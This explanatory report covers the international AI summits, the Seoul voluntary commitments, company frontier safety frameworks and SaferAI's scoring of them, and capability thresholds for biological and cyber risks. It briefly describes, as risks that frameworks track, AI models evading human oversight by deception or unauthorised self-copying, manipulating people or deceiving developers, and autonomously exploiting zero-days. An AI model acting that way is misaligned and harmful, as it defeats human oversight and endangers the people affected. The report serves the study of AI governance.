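# What the international AI summits asked of AI companies, and what the companies did

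## The four summits and what each asked of AI companies

At the international AI summits, governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea hosted the second in May 2024, France the third in February 2025 and India the fourth in February 2026. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027.

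The summits produced two kinds of text. A declaration is a joint statement by governments of what they believe and intend. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, here by a company, that creates no legal duty. A signatory, whether a company or a government, therefore risks little beyond its reputation if it does nothing. The promises still matter because they bear on how companies decide, mostly alone, whether the gains from building and releasing a powerful model justify the harm it might do.

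Many of the promises concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 no longer are, so a promise about frontier models applies to the ones companies build next. A safety institute is a government body that tests such models. A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will assess and respond to severe risks from its models.

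| Summit | Governments' text | What it meant for companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | Test models for harmful capabilities, be open about plans to manage them, cooperate with government testing |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit; hold back a model if safeguards cannot contain its risks |
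| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Paris statement: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Deadline for the frameworks; no new safety request |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi declaration: 88 endorsers at first, later 92 | Share data on how people use AI; test models in more languages |

### Bletchley Park: safety

At the close of the AI Safety Summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, explained why he had called it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that only the companies developing new models were testing them for safety, and "that must change". Governments also lacked a shared understanding of the risks. Time seemed short because participants expected much more powerful models within a year, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). About 150 people attended,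 including ministers, company heads and academics. Sunak invited China, although some people told him not to and others said he would never get its agreement.

The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", mainly through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

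The request to companies was mild. Governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing and "other appropriate measures". They also encouraged "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" on plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no deadline and names no company, and "context-appropriate" lets developers decide how much to publish.

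The same governments also agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach" that, in the UK government's text, "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". Even at the summit named for safety, governments wanted to maximise benefits but only to consider risks.

On the second day, a smaller group went further and reached an understanding on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The group included ten countries, the EU and nine companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one), but not China. Under the understanding, developers remain responsible for designing and running safety tests and for fixing the problems they find. Governments take a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release, especially for risks to national security and public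 safety. As its contribution, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, whose first task was to be ready to assess the models due in 2024. Sunak said the US decision to found a similar institute had made the partnership possible.

The UK government's summary also preserves a list of stronger ideas on which nobody agreed at Bletchley:

- Several participants thought that the voluntary commitments would in due course need a legal footing.
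- Another suggestion was to presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, perhaps once it passed a certain level of capability, so that it would have to clear "gates" before release.
- Some wanted governments to test models early in training rather than only around release.
- Participants also debated open-source models, which might carry particular risks but might equally help innovation and openness, including openness about safety techniques.

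On 27 October, days before the summit, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published their AI safety policies. Summit participants pressed every frontier developer to write and publish more such policies, and six months later companies formally promised to do so.

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Sunak had proposed an expert panel the week before, taking the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which governments seek a scientific consensus on the climate. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair a group of academics, and a panel of national representatives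 would advise him. The group would summarise existing research instead of producing new findings, and it would make no policy recommendations. The lack of recommendations probably made it easier for countries with very different laws to back the same document.

The report was meant to come out before the next summit. Bengio's group published only an interim version in time for the Seoul summit, in May 2024, and the first full report in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. According to the UK government, 30 countries have seats on the advisory panel. The report gave the summits a common account of the evidence but left it to governments and companies to decide what to do about it.

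### Seoul: safety, innovation and inclusivity

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers held their own session on the second. The governments produced three texts, all of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None of them lists China as a party. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same parties that had joined the Bletchley testing understanding, agreed to the Seoul Declaration and to an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement.

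Safety was no longer the only focus. The leaders called "safety, innovation, and inclusivity" interrelated goals, and the ministers gave each its own chapter. Even the annex on safety science ties safety to innovation, describing it as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". A government that accepts this wording has a reason to support safety work even if it cares only about growth, but it also has an excuse to drop safety work that doesn't contribute to growth.

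But the ministers described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley. They said AI could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. The UK government announced this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds. In the Australian government's copy of the statement, though, the ministers expressed only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

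Companies made firmer commitments than the ministers did. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"), a set of eight voluntary promises. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and included the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, although the Chinese government had not signed the texts agreed by other governments.

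The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also contains a promise that commentators seldom discuss. Besides committing to testing and security, the companies affirmed that they would build and release frontier models "to help address the world's greatest challenges". They are therefore obliged, at least morally, both to release models and to hold some back. If these obligations conflict, a company may weigh benefit against harm as it likes while a model's risks stay below the threshold, but once the risks reach it and safeguards cannot reduce them, no benefit justifies going ahead.

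The signatories interpreted the commitments differently. In the UK government's press release for them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Nick Clegg of Meta praised open access to models as a source of innovation and value. Aidan Gomez of Cohere wanted to prioritize the risks most likely to cause problems. He listed misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns, which are very different from biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as a foundation for domestic law. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

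### Paris: action

France enlarged the summit and renamed it the AI Action Summit. It was held on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-host, and drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, "action" meant adopting AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and attract investment. He announced commitments of more than €109 billion for France.

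The summit was also the deadline for the safety frameworks. CSIS found that many of the Seoul signatories had met it, but that none presented its framework at the event because companies preferred to show new products. Nine months earlier, Inflection AI had said in the UK government's press release that it looked forward to discussing the frameworks in France. Organisations were still signing the commitments, and on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, the UK government added more of them to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four companies in all have joined the original sixteen.

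In the joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), governments listed their priorities as wider access to AI, trustworthy and open systems, innovation without market concentration, good jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Safety gets one short paragraph. Its first sentence makes the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", a stronger claim about how the two relate than any made at Bletchley. The second only "note[s]" the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits. Signatories asked companies for no new safety measures and did not mention whether companies had carried out the old ones. The statement also omits the shared thresholds that ministers had hoped for in Seoul.

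Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (CSIS counts 61 signatories). The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. According to CSIS, the United States objected to the emphasis on multilateral bodies and to the passages on inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The United Kingdom had founded the summit series and the United States had most of the leading developers, so their refusal weakened whatever pressure the statement might have put on companies.

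People who had welcomed Bletchley were unhappy with the change. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Days later the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Safety work continued, and researchers and officials discussed loss of control at length in the side events, but without the heads of government, whose attention had been the reason for holding a summit.

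### New Delhi: impact

India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. The name reflected another shift in focus, from the misuse of models and the investment needed to build them to what happens once people use them. The New Delhi declaration had 88 endorsers at first and later 92, well above the Paris total. Broad support helps a host that wants developing countries to take part, but a text that so many governments can accept is unlikely to demand much of any company.

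Thirteen developers made their own pledges, the New Delhi commitments, on sharing usage data and testing models in more languages. Both could reveal harm, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and usage data may show who is losing work. But neither pledge commits a developer to delay or withhold anything, whereas in Seoul the companies had promised to limit what they would release.

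### Whether safety slows useful technology

The most forceful case against the Bletchley approach came from US Vice President JD Vance, who told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He argued that restricting development would forgo gains in medicine, security and employment, and would favour incumbents because large firms can afford to comply and small ones cannot. He said the EU's data protection law had left smaller firms with endless legal costs, and that some had blocked European users. He also argued that a country that held itself back would lose ground to others, and said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).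 At the end, he allowed that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

The Swiss hosts of the Geneva summit start from the opposite premise, that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. On this view, a hospital or a bank will not rely on a system whose failures it cannot foresee, so safety work brings the benefits sooner. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, had already said in Seoul that AI's true potential would "only be unleashed if we're able to grip the risks". The signatories in Paris also included much the same idea in their statement.

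The two positions conflict less directly than they appear to in the speeches. Vance was criticizing laws, and the European rules he discussed at length govern personal data and online content. A voluntary promise to test a frontier model is a different kind of burden, and it falls on the largest developers, which he said regulation protects. His argument about losing ground applies better to voluntary testing, because a company that delays a release to test it gives its rivals time whether or not a law required the delay.

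The trust argument works well for everyday reliability, which customers can observe and will pay for, but the Seoul commitments mostly concern rare and severe events, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The victims would have had no part in the sale, and a customer may be content with a model that poses such a risk. Until an accident occurs, demand for trustworthy products therefore gives a company only a weak reason to keep its costliest Seoul promise, which is to withhold a model that people want to buy.

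## Writing and publishing a safety framework

A company must decide what it considers dangerous before it can keep the most demanding Seoul promise, to hold back a dangerous model. It records that decision in its safety framework. According to the text archived by AGORA, a company also demonstrates that it develops and deploys its models responsibly by publishing a framework. Outsiders can check the promise to publish more easily than most of the others because it had a deadline and an end product.

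### What the commitments require in writing

The eight commitments fall under three outcomes: managing risk (I to V), accountability inside the company (VI), and openness to outsiders (VII and VIII).

| Commitment | What the company must write down |
| --- | --- |
| I. Assess risks | How it assesses a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II. Set thresholds | The point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, how the company chose that point, and examples of situations beyond it |
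| III. Plan safeguards | How it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased models |
| IV. Plan for a breach | What it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model at all |
| V. Keep improving | How it will get better at I to IV and check that its safeguards still work |
| VI. Assign responsibility | Who carries out I to V, with what resources, and how the company reviews its own rules |
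| VII. Report publicly | How it has carried out I to VI, apart from information too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII. Explain outside involvement | What part governments, academics, civil society and the public play in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

The wording is firmer in some places than in others. Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But under commitment VIII a company need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so it could comply by stating that outsiders are not involved.

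Commitment VII lets a company withhold commercial information if publishing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes that judgement itself, even though its own secrets are at stake, but it should still share the details privately with its government or another trusted body.

Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, if they publish the changes and the reasons for them. They also affirmed a list of existing good practices, separate from the eight commitments, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

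All of this applies only to frontier models. But a framework is a plan for models a company may build later, so having nothing to assess yet is a poor reason for a signatory with weaker models not to publish one.

### The steps of a typical framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed this kind of document in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by the end of 2025 and identifies nine recurring elements, which together show roughly how a company works through the task.

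A safety framework begins by listing the risks the company will watch for. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common choices. Some companies also list the risk of models copying themselves to other computers, manipulating people or deceiving their developers. The Seoul text mentions severe risks without naming any, so the lists differ a lot. Google DeepMind covers five areas and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, covers two. Cohere lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which fits its chief executive's remarks in Seoul about prioritising more likely harms.

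A good framework then traces how each risk could lead to actual harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the risk-management group SaferAI, gives an example from Meta. In it, an attacker automates a break-in to a well-protected corporate network, chaining several techniques together to demand a ransom or steal secrets at much lower cost than hiring criminals. For that, a model would need to solve complex hacking exercises as well as a professional could, a skill Meta can test for even though it cannot test for the catastrophe itself.

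Next the company chooses its tests and says when it will run them. A model may look harmless because the testers did not try hard enough. Seven of the twelve companies say they will try to draw out a model's full capabilities, for instance by giving it extra training or tools, as a determined attacker would. Nine say when or how often they test. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests every three months or whenever performance has grown sixfold, whichever comes first. Microsoft repeats its tests at least every six months because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

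Nine of the companies also set thresholds, which usually describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company must act. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA did not.

The company then ties safeguards to the results. All twelve companies describe measures against misuse, such as refusals and monitoring. Eleven also describe how they protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The level of detail varies greatly. Amazon devotes nearly three pages to security and names its encryption standards, whereas xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Nine companies also state conditions for not releasing a model, and eight state conditions for halting its development.

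Somebody has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, under the version of its framework then in force, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision, and the board and an outside trust received the reports. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership can decide without the group, but the board can reverse the decision. G42 gives the task to a board made up of its general counsel and three executives responsible for AI and technology risk. In most of the companies, according to Stelling and colleagues, the chief executive keeps wide discretion. This means the person who judges the danger of a release is often also responsible for the company's revenue.

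Finally, all twelve companies say how they will revise the document. Anthropic has revised its framework most visibly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, the first from September 2023, four dated between February and May 2026, and one later. Frequent revision may mean that a company is learning, but it also gives the company repeated chances to drop a promise just before it becomes hard to keep.

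The Seoul signatories promised to explain changes to their frameworks, but some haven't. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside teams test its safeguards. By August that commitment was gone, and xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its framework, but in the next version it replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either change. They contrast this with Anthropic, which in February 2026 removed an important promise to pause but explained why at length. Anthropic complied with the Seoul text on that point, since signatories may weaken their frameworks if they explain why.

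### Who published a framework

In late 2025, METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. IBM had summarised its existing rules on AI, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as the kind of document promised in Seoul.

| Status in late 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
| --- | --- | --- |
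| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Neither | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The number of published frameworks has grown slowly since the Paris deadline. In an earlier edition of the index, METR listed eleven, when NVIDIA had not yet published one and xAI had only a draft. Stelling and colleagues, whose study covers events up to early 2026, again counted twelve and named the same six companies as having published nothing. That is the most recent count for the whole group, and a company may have published since. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers noted fuller frameworks from five companies already on the list, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and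 xAI, as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

Stelling and colleagues regarded those same five companies as leading in model capabilities, so every developer in that group has a framework. Seven other companies have published one too, which shows that a company does not need a leading model to do so. The companies without a framework have had time to write one, and they could use the sample that METR drafted for developers below the frontier.

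A company can also publish a framework without doing everything the eight commitments require. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group led by Tyler Johnston, made the first systematic check, grading the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten had not fulfilled every component of the promise, including Meta, which had published its framework a week before the deadline. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The grades are one group's opinion and depend heavily on how strictly a grader reads phrases such as "as appropriate". Still, they explain how a think tank could report that many signatories had met the deadline while a watchdog reported that most had fallen short.

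### The pledge by Chinese developers

The only Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments are Zhipu AI, which signed in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined later. None of the three had a framework at the last count. Most of China's best-known developers made domestic commitments instead. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance.

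*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that these companies agreed to assess the safety of models before making them public, keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. This overlaps with Seoul commitments I and III. But the paper reports no promise to set thresholds, publish a framework or withhold a model whose risks the developer cannot reduce. It recommends that Chinese regulators require such frameworks.

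The promise to test before release also added less in China than it would have elsewhere. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required developers whose services are open to the public and could influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment. But those assessments deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and much less with catastrophic risks.

In July 2025 the industry updated its pledge, and five more companies signed. The new text mentions assessing the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a document much closer to the Seoul model. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's development or release. However,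 the document is a non-binding template for other developers.

When companies don't publish their safety work, it is hard to know what the summit commitments have changed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but did not disclose the evaluations. It may be doing some of what the Seoul signatories promised, but outsiders cannot check.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

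METR's comparison records whether a framework includes an element, while the SaferAI study rates how fully each company has worked it out, and its results look much worse. For instance, METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but no company scored above 49% for governance in the SaferAI study.

Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have managed severe risks for decades. They turned it into 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

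- Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and the paths by which each could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would measure whether it has exceeded that level.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and checks on whether they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who may challenge the decision, and what outsiders learn about it.

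A framework receives one of seven marks for each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
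| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
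| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Anthropic's 26% for risk identification shows how the weighting works. The dimension has three parts:

- Known risks (weight 40%). Anthropic received 50% for covering them and 25% for justifying what it left out. The two count equally, which gives 37.5%.
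- Unknown risks (weight 20%). Anthropic received 0%.
- Risk modelling (weight 40%). Anthropic received 25% for publishing its models of how harm could occur, 21.25% for its method and 50% for having outsiders validate them. With weights of 40, 40 and 20%, that gives 28.5%.

The score for the dimension is therefore 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 28.5 = 26.4, or 26% after rounding. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four dimension scores, (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25, or 34%.

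Some of the rankings mean little because they rest on small differences in score. Justifying omitted risks counts for 5% of the total (half of a part worth 40% of a dimension worth 25%), and OpenAI received 50% for it. Had the scorers chosen the next mark up, 75%, OpenAI's total would have risen by 1.25 points, to roughly the same level as Anthropic's. The large gaps, such as the one between Anthropic and Cohere, would remain after many such changes.

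The bottom row of the table is the most useful result for a company that wants to improve. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest mark that any company received on each criterion, using the same weights. The resulting hypothetical framework scores 54%, three times the median of 18%. Every element in it already exists in some company's framework, which makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody could commit to more. But one company might not be able to adopt them all, and a practice that suits NVIDIA might not work at OpenAI.

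The gap between the median and the best combination is widest for governance, at 55 percentage points. These practices are old and well understood in banking and aviation, and individual AI companies have adopted some of them. G42 has a formal risk committee of managers, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. But seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, and eight scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem may be that companies have not adopted methods that already exist.

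The top score for analysis and evaluation, 39%, is the lowest of any area, and Stelling and colleagues call it the weakest area overall, although the median for identification is a point lower. They suggest that the methods it requires may not exist yet. Nobody has a settled way to estimate how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. That is a fair excuse for not giving numbers, but it is a weaker excuse for not consulting others. The Seoul signatories said they would define thresholds with input from trusted actors, yet eleven of the twelve companies scored 0% for seeking public or regulatory guidance on how much risk to accept, and Google DeepMind scored 10%.

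Under one criterion, a company that accepts more risk than other dangerous industries do should justify this, for example with an analysis showing why the benefits outweigh the additional danger. All twelve companies scored 0%. Companies often say in public that the benefits of AI are enormous, but none of them has used its framework to explain how much danger those benefits would justify.

Companies' plans to search for unfamiliar risks are almost as weak. Nine companies scored 0% for any plan to look for dangers outside their existing categories before release, and the other three scored 10% at most. A company that tests only for the dangers it has listed will probably not notice a new one until it has harmed someone. The first version of OpenAI's framework described a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, but OpenAI later dropped the passage.

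Smaller companies, outside the five leading developers, got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues say this could mean that the leaders can learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models can promise more because they are less likely to have to act on it. The second explanation is plausible, because a company gives up little by promising to stop at a dangerous level of capability that it doesn't expect to reach.

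SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but readers should treat G42's position with some caution.

### Whether the scores reward paperwork

The study scores each framework as written, so a company could do well by writing a careful framework and then ignoring it, while a more cautious company with a vague framework would do badly. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the usual public report on a model's tests and safeguards, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The study also gives credit for having a process without judging its quality, so a threshold set too high to catch anything could still score well.

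The SaferAI study ranks Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that considers a broader range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to wording: Meta made more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind more often left itself discretion.

Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with a low score may still have good internal practices, but they defend judging companies by their frameworks. They argue that a framework is a standing commitment, while a system card or research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic published work in 2022 on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems nobody has specified in advance. If the practice does not appear in Anthropic's current framework, an outsider cannot tell whether the company still does it. Stelling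 and colleagues add that including every publication would favour large companies, which publish more, and that companies ought to disclose what the criteria cover anyway. They respond to the worry that detailed promises expose a company to legal liability by arguing that this exposure is the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

The defence holds for the promise itself. The Seoul signatories chose to demonstrate responsible development by publishing, so they can hardly object when readers judge them by what they published. But the scores do not measure compliance, since the Seoul text requires no internal audit or executive risk officer, and they cannot show which company is safest. Stelling and colleagues themselves conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to develop their own practice than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

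The companies also do not score well on assessments that include their conduct. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers consider much more than frameworks, and in July 2026 they gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, which has a framework, failed, as did Mistral, which had none at the last count, and DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul.

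Outsiders can compare each version of a framework with the last, and each release with the promises then in force, without anyone's permission. Someone independent has to check what happens inside a company. G42 has promised annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could approve every step without considering whether the model was safe to release. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute said that even some of the newest frameworks still lacked independent audits.

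## Setting a danger threshold and acting when a model reaches it

In Seoul, the signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it, but they did not agree on what to measure. A company can estimate the risk itself, or it can test what the model can do and treat certain abilities as a warning. Companies have mostly chosen to test abilities.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

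A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company lets its model add at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is an expected toll of one death a year. The company estimates that five groups a year will attempt such an attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without the model and 0.5% with it. The model therefore adds 0.4 percentage points per group, or about 2 percentage points a year for all five.

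| Situation | Added chance of an attack per year | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's limit | 0.01% | 1 |
| No safeguards | 2% | 200 |
| Safeguards stop 95% of the added risk | 0.1% | 10 |
| Safeguards stop 99.5% of the added risk | 0.01% | 1 |

The calculation shows how effective the safeguards have to be. Stopping 95% of the added risk would still leave ten times the acceptable amount. The company also has to state how much harm it will accept, so anyone can compare that harm with the model's benefits, such as the lives it might save through medical research.

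The inputs, however, are guesses. If attackers made one attempt every two years instead of five a year, safeguards that stop 95% of them would be just good enough, but nobody can observe attempts well enough to know the true rate. A limit on expected deaths alone also treats a 1% chance of 100 deaths the same as a 0.01% chance of 10,000, so a company that worries more about catastrophes needs a separate limit for each size of harm.

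A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A company can test for that ability without guessing how many attackers exist. It can run the test before release, and often during training, when there is still time to add safeguards. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes capability as a proxy for risk, meaning that companies presume a model with certain abilities is too dangerous unless they protect it.

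Measurability also affects which dangers a company tracks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe danger that nobody can test for may therefore get less attention.

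A model's abilities are also an incomplete proxy for its risk. A model that anyone can download poses a different risk from an equally capable one that only a few vetted security firms can use. Companies therefore judge safeguards separately once a model reaches the threshold, but they usually don't give numbers for that judgement. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it doesn't state what probability of such harm is acceptable, only that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Readers can't tell whether one chance in a hundred would be low enough, or one in a million, or whether a very useful model would be allowed more risk.

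A company could use both methods, with a capability test to decide when to worry and a rough risk estimate to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. According to METR, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to define levels of risk by capability and lets them add risk estimates.

### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The leading companies have all set thresholds for help with biological weapons, but at different levels. METR recorded the wording below in December 2025. OpenAI was still applying its version in September 2026, while Anthropic has replaced its own. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

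| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN-3: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them | CBRN-4: substantially improves the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state |
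| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN uplift level 1: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | METR lists only one level |

The three lower thresholds all concern attackers who would struggle on their own. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines matter because a company that measured its model against rival chatbots could find that each new model added only a little danger, even as the total grew.

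Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, since expected harm is probability multiplied by size. But it gives no number for "severe scale", so two careful people could disagree about whether a model had reached it.

The higher thresholds differ more. OpenAI looks for new weapons or full automation, while Anthropic looked at what a state could gain. A model that helped a government produce a known agent much faster might have met Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Companies also give similar capabilities different labels. Microsoft uses "Critical" for a model that makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon, which OpenAI would probably call "High". Two models that their developers report as below the top level may therefore not be equally safe.

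### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach a Critical threshold, which it reached for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

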